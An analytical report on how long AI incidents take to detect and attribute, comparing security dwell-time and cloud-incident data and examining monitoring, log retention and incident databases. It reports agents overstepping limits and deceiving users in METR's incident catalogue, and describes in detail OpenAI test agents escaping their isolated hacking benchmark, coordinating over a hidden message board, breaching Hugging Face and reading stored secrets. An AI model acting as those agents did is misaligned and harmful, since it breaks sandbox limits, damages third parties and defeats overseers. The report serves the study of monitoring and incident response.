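The British Post Office scandal shows how long misattribution can last even when no AI is involved. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office treated them as missing money. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 branch operators and staff of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data.

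The harm was obvious to the accused from the first day, but it took 20 years to attribute it officially to the Post Office's Horizon software. Many recalled Post Office helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. Most defendants never saw Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, and English courts presumed that computers worked properly unless someone produced evidence that they didn't. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained bugs that could cause false shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

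Horizon ran on conventional software, so neither random outputs nor machine learning can explain the delay. An organisation can delay attribution for decades by refusing to believe evidence it already has. The case doesn't show that AI adds nothing to the delay, because the victims of Horizon also faced a version of diffuse causation. Each branch saw only its own accounts, much as each job applicant sees only their own rejection.

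### What agents leave behind

An AI agent can leave a more detailed record of its actions than a human employee does. Its transcript can contain its instructions, every command it ran, each response it received and its written reasoning. When a human employee makes a mistake, an investigator may have only a few emails and the employee's memory of events from months before. Hugging Face's reconstruction of a break-in at the company covers roughly 17,600 agent actions over five days in July, according to Recorded Future.

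The broadest evidence on whether monitors could use such records comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue of cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR began it for a pilot study in spring 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The catalogue has 44 incidents:

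| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 |
| Anthropic's published reports on its models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the pilot, anonymously | 2 |

METR graded each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task (overreach) and what it did to hide this (deception). The grades depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In 25 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived. In five of the 44 incidents it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. METR therefore judged that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied".

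The judgement is important because it covers deceptive agents, which should be among the hardest to catch. But the catalogue includes only incidents that someone caught, so it would omit an agent that erased its traces. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to report or notice. It also chose its own 18 cases because they were interesting, after a quick review of more than 100 solutions in which models had cheated. The catalogue therefore shows that monitoring could have caught a varied set of known failures, but not what share of all failures monitoring would catch.

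Agents may also get better at hiding their actions. Kapoor and Narayanan take some comfort that the public learned of "rogue" agents while the agents were still bad at covering their traces, but some of those in the Hugging Face incident had already disguised their commands.

### Letting a model read the records

An AI model can read millions of transcripts, which no person could do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this on past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The AI judges first looked for conversations where the user became more upset or frustrated. They then examined whether something ChatGPT did might explain the change, quoted the evidence, and grouped similar cases.

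ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the user's mood worsened as in other conversations. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT supplied code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all of their data. In another, ChatGPT promised for hours to deliver work, although it couldn't do that work in the background. The judges also found some faults that the users seemed not to have noticed.

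The judges had no list of faults to look for, so the method is relevant to failures that nobody has imagined. OpenAI compared the judges' findings for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and the differences between the models matched ones that users and the company had already described. Newer models were also better judges. On a test set that human experts had labelled for severity, GPT-5 found more of the real faults than o3, with fewer false alarms, and o3 beat o1, which was about a year old at the time. This suggests that a company can detect faults sooner by using a better model as the monitor.

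But a search that starts from unhappy users will tend to miss harmful behaviour that users like. Many users, for example, liked the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, at least at first. Sheahan also does not report how soon after each conversation the judges found the fault, so the work shows that automated review can find hidden failures, but not how many days it saves.

A monitor helps only where a company runs it. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but the agents were working in an internal test with some safeguards switched off.

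### How records separate one cause from another

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a method for finding the cause of a failure, based on the way investigators study human error in aviation and other industries. They sort possible causes into three groups:

- *System factors* come from how people built the agent. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, its standing instructions, and its scaffolding, the ordinary code that passes information between the model and its tools.
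- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible faults in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good plan incorrectly. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive errors that come just before the incident. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and its changes, and information about the tools.

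Suppose a small museum uses an agent to pay its suppliers. On 3 March the agent pays a £4,800 roofing bill, then pays it again an hour later. The bookkeeper discovers the second payment on 2 April while checking the bank statement. It could have at least three explanations, and two records are enough to choose between them. The payment company's log shows whether the company confirmed the first payment, and the log from the agent's scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools) shows whether that confirmation reached the model.

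| Did the payment company send a confirmation? | Did it reach the model? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Contextual factor: the payment tool failed to report a successful payment |
| Yes | No | System factor: the scaffolding lost the confirmation |
| Yes | Yes | Cognitive error: the agent overlooked or misread it |

If the museum has a record of only the agent's final actions, it sees two payments an hour apart, which is consistent with all three explanations. If it also has the payment company's log but not the scaffolding's, it can't tell whether the agent ignored the confirmation or never received it. Each explanation calls for a different repair, so a wrong guess could leave the fault in place.

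Other records can reveal earlier causes. The developer's change log might show that on 1 March the developer shortened the tool responses that the scaffolding passes on, which would explain the lost confirmation. The museum's instruction, "make sure every bill is paid today", might have encouraged the agent to try again. The payment company, the museum and the developer therefore each hold part of the evidence, and the investigation can go only as fast as the slowest of them hands it over.

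As outsiders, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan lacked these records when they examined EchoLeak. From the public advisories, they could tell that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's own or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway.

The framework explains why the museum's agent paid twice, but not why the museum took 30 days to notice. None of its three groups covers supervision or company practice. Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, as a model, and two of its four levels are unsafe supervision and organisational influences. To explain a delay, an investigator would have to add those two levels back.

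### Too many records, or too few

Stored records do not shorten a delay if there are too many for staff to review. Suppose an operator uses a monitor to check a million transcripts a day, and ten of them contain an incident. The monitor catches 90% of incidents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, so it raises about 10,000 alerts, of which nine are real. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take more than 200 people working full time. Staff who find that more than 99.9% of alerts are false will probably stop reading them closely. When nobody escalates an alert, the cause can therefore be a poor monitor as well as a careless team.

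If a second monitor were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would reduce the 10,000 alerts to about 108, eight of them real. Three people could read those in a day. But two monitors based on similar models will probably make some of the same errors, so the second would remove fewer false alarms or miss the same incidents as the first.

For privacy reasons, companies limit how long they keep records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. OpenAI took about 58 days to recognise the Medicare incident, but could still investigate it because it had kept the records of its internal runs. Under a 30-day limit, the transcript would already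 have been deleted. Under the same limit, a deployer that needs 33 months of data to detect a small rise in bad outcomes, as in the earlier example, would have lost nearly all of the individual records by the time it detected the rise.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. That works only if someone notices the incident before the default period ends. They also suggest keeping logs for longer from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. This would protect the evidence of slow incidents but reduce privacy somewhat.

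Even a transcript that survives may be incomplete, and a model's written reasoning may leave out or misrepresent what led to its actions.

Transcripts are also much better evidence about agents than about other AI systems. For example, no one can detect age bias in a hiring model's scores until someone links them to applicants' ages. So the claim that AI leaves better evidence than people is strong for an agent that breaks into a computer, but weak for a model that slightly lowers thousands of scores.

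### What each side would have to show

If organisations cause the delay, it should largely disappear when they monitor their systems well. Testing this requires defining good monitoring in advance, by specifying which records a company must keep, how often it must check them, and who must act on a warning and by when. Otherwise, defenders of the view could explain away any late discovery by calling the monitoring inadequate. At companies that meet the standard, incidents should come to light about as quickly as the companies review their records, and no later than comparable failures that do not involve AI.

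Companies could measure part of this delay by planting known failures in their logs and timing how long staff take to act on them. The nearest published evidence comes from exercises that a think tank ran in April and June 2025, in which participants worked through an emergency at an AI company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Either side could cite this result, because the gap might be due to underinvestment or to models improving faster than any monitoring can.

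Those who blame AI itself would have to find delays that persist at companies that monitor well. Late discoveries at companies that kept no logs or ignored their alerts are not evidence for their view. Their best examples would be small effects spread over many deployers, each of which keeps full records and reads them promptly but sees nothing unusual. They would also have to compare these cases with non-AI products that have equally small effects, because problems with a drug or a conventional program might take just as long to detect.

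## Whether measured delays are longer for AI incidents

Judging whether AI incidents take longer to detect requires good figures for failures that don't involve AI. The best come from computer security, where investigators have long tried to work out the day an intruder got in and the day somebody noticed. The evidence on AI is less direct because it mostly covers who reported a fault, how long a repair took and when a story reached a database, rather than how long the fault went undetected.

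### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder is inside a network before someone detects them. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations the firm carried out in 2025. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and 10 days in 2023, according to Fixed Intel.

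The 2025 figure does not show the large differences between kinds of intrusion. The medians for internal and external discovery come from a summary by longform.social, and the other figures come from Mandiant.

| Intrusions in the 2025 data | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| All | Median 14 days |
| The victim found the intruder itself | Median 9 days |
| An outside party told the victim | Median 25 days |
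| Espionage | Median 122 days |
| North Koreans working in IT jobs under false identities | Median 122 days |
| Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy type of malware | Mean 393 days |

Victims found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. In ransomware cases, the attackers told the victims 44% of the time.

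The fall since 2015 suggests that organisations can shorten delays a great deal, but better monitoring may not explain all of the fall. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it sends its demand, which ends the dwell time, so a rise in ransomware would lower the median even if defenders had not improved. Mandiant thinks espionage and North Korean IT workers probably account for the small rise in the median in 2025, when espionage groups went from 8% to 16% of the groups it observed.

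BRICKSTORM goes undetected for so long partly because it runs on network equipment that can't support the usual detection software. Kutscher (2026) notes in *M-Trends 2026* that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. By the time they find an intruder who arrived more than a year earlier, the record of how the intruder got in is gone. The long detection delay also makes attribution harder, even though no AI is involved.

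Mandiant does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so its figures are close to a baseline for failures without AI. The baseline is imperfect because intruders try to hide and most faulty AI systems do not. The North Korean cases may be the closest parallel to incidents involving AI agents, since both involve access that somebody granted. Whether OpenAI was slow to recognise the Medicare incident depends on the comparison, because it took roughly 58 days, about four times Mandiant's overall median but less than half the median for the North Korean cases.

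### Why 14 days and 183 days can both be right

IBM's annual survey of data breaches gives a much longer delay. In the latest survey, 602 organisations in 16 countries took an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that the total rose 2.5% from a year earlier to 247 days, the first increase after five years of improvement.

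IBM's figure is 13 times Mandiant's, but IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. The same set of breaches could produce both figures. If five breaches took 3, 8, 14, 40 and 850 days to find, the median would be the middle value, 14 days. The mean would be 915 / 5, or 183 days, because the slowest breach accounts for most of the total.

The median delay describes a typical incident, whereas the mean is a better guide to total harm if harm builds up steadily until someone steps in. The argument from diffuse causation is mostly about a minority of very slow cases, so AI incidents could have a shorter median delay than other failures and still have a longer mean.

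Mandiant and IBM also count different kinds of cases. Mandiant counts intrusions that it investigated, so its sample leaves out organisations that handled a break-in alone or never noticed one. IBM's figures come from interviews with organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). A Mandiant case usually involves someone who broke in deliberately and stayed, whereas a data breach can end within hours, even if the company finds out six months later.

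IBM's average already includes AI incidents, so it isn't a clean baseline either. Alston & Bird note that the share of organisations reporting incidents that involved AI models or applications rose from 13% to 21% in a year. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that in IBM's 2025 edition, incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without permission, cost an average of $200,000 more. IBM thought this was probably because they take longer to detect and contain than incidents involving authorised AI. If so, the difference in delay comes from whether the organisation knew about the tool, which fits the organisational view.

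### Microsoft's comparison of cloud incidents

The closest like-for-like comparison is in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. It compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services, such as the one that sells access to OpenAI's models, with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services over the same period and in the same reporting system.

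| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, rather than monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among human reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Different monitors per 100 monitor-reported incidents | 25.9 | 74.4 |
| Average time to mitigate, in normalised units | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents fixed by improvised, one-off measures | 22.4% | 54.7% |

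Microsoft's monitors missed a larger share of incidents on AI services than on other services, and a larger share of their alarms were false. Usually an operator can reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other. For example, if an alert goes off when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour, lowering the threshold to 2% will miss fewer faults but give more false alarms. When both error rates are higher, adjusting the threshold is unlikely to be enough, and the operator probably needs better signals.

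However, the study identifies who raised the alarm without measuring how long the fault had existed by then. A customer might complain two minutes after a service fails, while a monitor that averages over an hour might take longer. People probably tend to be slower than monitors, especially with faults that don't stop the service, but the published figures can't show by how much.

Much of the difference may come from the age of the services. Chen and colleagues found that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adaptations of ones built for other kinds of service. A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Assume that incidents were spread evenly across the services, and that people reported only 13.7% of them in the finished AI services, the same as elsewhere. The unfinished services would then need a rate of about 67% to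 produce the overall 38.3%:

(38.3 − 0.541 × 13.7) / 0.459 ≈ 67

That is high but plausible for a product that engineers are still testing by hand. Immaturity could therefore explain the whole gap, but the data do not establish that it does. Comparing new AI services with other cloud services of the same age would help separate the two explanations.

Mitigation time bears on attribution because engineers often have to diagnose a fault before they can fix it. Going by the two averages, AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents, although the paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which doesn't match them. Microsoft withheld the real durations, so the difference in hours or days is unknown. AI services have more incidents reported by people, and these take longer to fix than incidents detected by monitors. That explains at most part of the difference, because AI incidents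 also took longer within each type of detection, level of severity and kind of fix.

Chen and colleagues attribute some of the extra time to the number of possible causes for each symptom. A strange answer can come from a faulty processor, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service. But mitigation time is only a loose measure of attribution delay, because engineers sometimes restore an earlier version before they know what went wrong.

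Most of these incidents also had little to do with harmful answers. Of the serious cases the researchers read in detail, 49.8% were slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Invalid outputs made up 14.5%, including 10.7% in which the quality of answers fell. The study is mainly evidence about keeping AI services running, and none of its categories would cover a biased hiring model.

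Newer data from Microsoft suggest that monitors now catch a larger share of incidents. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs language models. Automatic systems detected about 74% of them. People found the other 26% or so, compared with 38.3% in the earlier study. Monitoring may have improved as the services matured.

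The two figures cover different incidents, though. Ranganathan and colleagues left out lower-severity cases, and at least 155 of their 156 incidents came with a standard web error code, such as the one for an internal server failure. Software can easily count these codes, but a fluent wrong answer produces none, so the 74% is weak evidence of how often monitors catch bad answers. The researchers also list low traffic, misconfigured alerts and missing measurements as reasons for late detection, all of which occur in ordinary software too.

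### What the incident databases contain

Company records cover faults that engineers treat as incidents, while public databases cover a wider range of harm but depend on someone outside the company hearing about it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026), a study of what companies tell investors about AI risks, combined three of these databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026. Two curated collections, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, supplied 2,872 of them, and the OECD's monitor, which groups news reports by event, supplied the other 6,129.

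These collections depend heavily on the news. Mengesha and colleagues warn that the collections over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent chronic and diffuse ones. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) add that journalists tend to favour stories that are new, emotional, about a particular person, or involve a clear harm such as a death. They also note that a report can take days, weeks or months to enter a database.

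Selective reporting affects measured delays as well as incident counts. A crash is news on the day it happens, but a scoring model that slightly disadvantages thousands of people becomes news only when someone publishes a study, files a lawsuit or leaks a document. If none of these happens, the incident is missing from the database and the average delay doesn't include it.

Companies rarely report AI incidents in the documents they file for investors, so researchers can't rely on those filings for dates. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event. The company responsible reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%. The filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so the low figure doesn't mean that companies broke any rule.

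Database entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries they found for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm, because a few described whole groups of users. If each entry counts once, a delay that affects one person has the same weight as one that affects 100,000.

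Social media can reveal incidents that journalists miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,420 transcripts of AI conversations and command-line sessions that people had shared on X. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which a system appeared to pursue its own aims covertly or did something related, such as ignoring a direct instruction. They argue that this kind of monitoring could pick up signals within minutes of a post. However, the method finds only what a user has already noticed and shared, so it could shorten the time between a user noticing an incident and the incident being publicly recorded, but not the time it takes users to notice.

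### A median lag of 117 days

Allmendinger and colleagues needed to know when each harm began so they could check what the company had told investors beforehand. They used a language model to search each incident's record and the articles it cited for a start date, and found one for 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. Where the database also listed a date for the incident, that date was a median of 117 days after the harm began. The middle half of the lags ran from 5 to 485 days (about 16 months).

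It would be a mistake to compare 117 days with Mandiant's 14 and conclude that AI incidents take eight times as long to detect. Mandiant stops counting when the victim learns of the intrusion, and the database lag often runs until the public does. In the Medicare case, the time to public disclosure was 98 days, 40 days longer than the detection delay. Several features of the data also distort the lag, in both directions:

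- **Rounded dates.** If the records gave only a month or a year for the start, the researchers used its first day. On average this adds about two weeks to the lag for a known month and about six months for a known year.
- **Listing dates that are really event dates.** Where the AI Incident Database lists an incident under the date of the event itself, the lag is close to zero however long the incident stayed hidden. This probably explains some of the very short lags.
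- **Long episodes.** The researchers treated an ongoing harm and the lawsuits that followed as a single incident. The lag may then cover years in which many people already knew about the problem.
- **Missing start dates.** More than half of the incidents have none. If all of those had very short lags, the true median would be close to zero, and if all had very long ones, it would be more than the longest lag in the data.
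- **Undiscovered incidents.** Right truncation shortens the lags for recent years.

A trend in the lag would be hard to interpret for another reason. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw incident counts reflect the amount of use and the willingness to report as well as the amount of harm. Changes in reporting can affect lags too. If newspapers assign more reporters to AI, stories will appear sooner, and the median lag will fall even if companies detect their own failures no faster.

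The researchers have released their data, which could still yield a proper distribution of delays. An analyst would begin with incidents whose start date is known to the day, and replace the listing date with the date of the earliest article. Many articles also mention when the company or the victim found out. Recording that date separately would divide the total lag into a detection delay and the time the incident then took to become public. The analyst would then correct for truncation and report sudden and gradual harms separately.

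Reports about medical devices may offer better dates than news stories. In the United States, a report of an injury or malfunction usually gives both the date of the event and the date the regulator received the report. AI devices go through the same system as conventional ones, so researchers could measure delays for both groups in the same way. The interval between a device's approval and its recall would be a poor substitute. If a fault first appears in a device's third year on the market, that interval is more than two years even if the manufacturer catches the fault within a day.

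### How many incidents were silent

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 real incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and classified each by how it came to light. In 19 of them (53%), no alert went off, and someone discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Bajaj calls these failures silent. She also added 14 composite cases based on patterns in companies, but left them out of this percentage.

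With only 36 cases, the true share of silent incidents could plausibly lie anywhere between about 37% and 68%, even if the cases were a random sample. They are not, because incidents that reach a court or a regulator tend to be severe and disputed. One of the 36, the Post Office Horizon scandal, involved conventional accounting software. Five of the 19 silent cases were failures of the tests or measurements themselves, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without that category, 14 of 31 cases were silent, or 45%.

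The reported delays also conflict with the definition. Bajaj at one point describes silent failures as those that people discover weeks to months later, but gives a median time to detection of 72 hours for the 36 incidents. If the 19 silent failures among them had all taken weeks or longer to detect, the median would be at least that long too. She also classes a change in GPT-4's behaviour in March 2023 as silent, although developers noticed it after about 168 hours, or one week. The label seems to describe how people found a failure rather than how long they took.

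The reliability check does not settle this. A second engineer labelled the type of failure in 20 of the incidents and agreed with Bajaj on all 20, but Bajaj alone judged whether an incident was silent.

Bajaj's figure also lacks a comparison group, and it seems less remarkable next to one from computer security. In 48% of Mandiant's investigations, the victim learned of the intrusion from an outside party or the attacker. The two measures differ, because Bajaj would count a failure found through an employee's manual review as silent, while Mandiant would count it as internal discovery. Still, organisations' own alarms commonly miss serious failures of any kind.

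Bajaj distinguishes two kinds of hidden failure, and this distinction may be more useful than her percentage. A failure is *incidentally* hidden if a known type of monitor would have caught it but nobody had installed one, and *structurally* hidden if nothing the organisation could observe would have revealed it. Bajaj judges that most of the failures in three of her categories (changes in a model's behaviour, faults in connecting a model to other software, and faulty evaluation) were incidentally hidden, which supports those who blame missing monitoring.

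Her main example of structural blindness is a bug in a popular open-source library for training language models. A calculation used the average over a whole sequence where it should have used a separate value for each token. Training appeared to go well by every measure the developers saw, and a contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published formula. But a small test of the calculation could have caught it too, so even this case is arguably an ordinary software failure.

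### How large a fair comparison would have to be

None of these figures shows that AI incidents take longer to detect than comparable failures. The Microsoft study comes closest, but it covers who reports faults and how long repairs take, at one company whose AI services were young. The figures also don't show that AI incidents are detected just as quickly, because sources that depend on monitors or newspapers are least likely to include the small, scattered harms that seem most likely to be detected late.

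A study that could settle the question would need a good many cases, because delays vary so widely. It makes sense to compare the logarithms of the delays, so that a few extreme cases don't dominate the result. For a ratio r between the typical delays in two groups of equal size, the number of incidents needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × 2σ² / (ln r)²

σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and 7.85 again corresponds to 80% power at the 5% significance level. If the logarithms roughly follow a normal distribution, the quartiles of 5 and 485 days imply a σ of about 3.4.

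| AI incidents typically take | Incidents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | About 1,100 |
| Twice as long | About 380 |
| Ten times as long | About 35 |

Even if the 36 incidents were a perfectly chosen sample, comparing them with an equally large group could reliably detect only differences in delay of about tenfold or more. The 4,276 incidents with start dates would be enough to detect a difference of about a quarter, if the biases in those dates could be corrected.

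The AI data lack a matching set of non-AI failures. Researchers could draw one from the same newspapers over the same years, choosing cases with similar kinds of harm and numbers of victims, and date them by the same rules. They could then compare a crash caused by driver-assistance software with one caused by faulty brakes, and a biased scoring model with a biased paper questionnaire. The second pair would be much harder to find, because newspapers also miss slow and scattered harms when no AI is involved.

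## What caused the delays in the AI agent incidents of 2026

Averages don't yet show whether AI incidents take longer to discover than other incidents, but a few cases have dates precise enough to show where the delays occurred. In 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, filled a German wiki with posts, and sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. The first two cases are by far the best documented.

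### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test internally and meant each agent to work alone, cut off from the internet. Agents left messages for one another in shared software, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

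| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet against the rules | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity brought down the shared software, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Took the software offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
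| 7 July | Security tests resumed | |
| 11–13 July | Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | The next day, asked as a customer whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Credentials found in the two companies' investigations matched | Told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |

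OpenAI staff first saw the behaviour on 26 May, but the company did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, 55 days later. The break-in did not begin until 11 July, so for the first 46 days OpenAI had only warnings to act on. It then took nine days to detect the break-in and attribute it to its agents. Counting all 55 days as a detection delay would overstate the time OpenAI took to recognise the breach sixfold, but counting only the nine would leave out the period when it could have prevented the breach.

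The starting date is also debatable. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July break-in, so whether it counts as a separate incident with its own delay depends on how "incident" is defined.

Failures to share information contributed significantly to the missed warnings. The responders who investigated the 27 June alert knew about the message board. But during OpenAI's response to the outage on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered. In Leveson's terms, feedback had reached one layer of the organisation and stopped there. The team that saw the activity in May also had information that might have helped.

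It is less clear that the on-call staff made a bad decision on 27 June. They saw agents acting suspiciously during a hacking test, which probably looked much like the test working as intended. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started on 7 July or later. It would have helped more to ask why agents were communicating at all and whether they would do so again. After OpenAI rebuilt the software on 6 July, agents had a new message board within three days.

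Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats the May and June sightings as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A fair judgement also depends on how many similar alerts came to nothing. Letting the run continue looks careless if on-call staff see one such alert a year, but if they see fifty a week, the problem is that nothing distinguished this alert from the rest.

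OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, the evidence existed and software could have found it, which supports the organisational view. However, OpenAI expanded that system and improved its searches using hindsight after the incident, and a monitor tuned on a known failure will usually detect that failure better than the next one. More than a day's notice is also much less than the 46 days that passed after the first sighting.

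### Two companies with part of the evidence each

Hugging Face found the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model helped sort the company's security data, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company cut off access on 13 July, about two and a half days after the agents got in, well below the median of 14 days in Mandiant's investigations. It had contained the attack and begun investigating before OpenAI told it anything, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which summarises a post-mortem by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

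Two and a half days is a short time for a human intruder, but hundreds of agents working in parallel can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's report shows that the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. The attack also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend may have contributed to the delay.

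At OpenAI on 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. AI can therefore make each hour of delay more damaging, even if it doesn't make detection slower.

Attribution took longer than detection. By 16 July, three days in, Hugging Face had answered one of the three questions of attribution. It had worked out that an AI agent system was responsible, partly because the intruder mixed highly skilled steps with pointless repetition. But it could not work out alone which model was behind the attack, and didn't even know whether the attacker was using a commercial service or a model that anyone can download.

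Hugging Face used AI agents to go through its record of the attack, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. The attacking agents had also left test code across Hugging Face's systems that was hard to tell apart from real malware. Staff rebuilt every machine they were unsure about, which came to about a third of the company's infrastructure.

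OpenAI read Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company on 17 July, but only to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that solved the case came two days later and concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the chain of events that led to the breach. While investigating the alert, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

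Hugging Face then reported that the name of an OpenAI server, and the outside account where the agents had stored their files, also appeared in its investigation. Each company therefore had traces that pointed to the other. Once they compared these traces, attribution took less than a day. If they had compared them on 16 July, they might have saved up to four days, although OpenAI did not recover some of its evidence until after the alert on 19 July.

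According to Red Sky Alliance, Reuters reported that OpenAI took a week to discover what had happened. OpenAI said Reuters' reporting contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them. The delay was a week if counted from 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access. It was nine days if counted from when the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and 11 days if counted from 9 July, the date of the first action that Hugging Face recovered from the wider campaign.

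Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) on 27 July, then corrected several points. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* sets out these corrections. The whole campaign had lasted about four and a half days, but the agents had spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face. The company was still revising its account of who had been involved on 30 July, nineteen days after the intrusion began, when it clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems the agents used.

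### What the outside inquiry could examine

OpenAI let outsiders study the incident while it was still investigating, which is rare. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and their last visit ended on 16 August.

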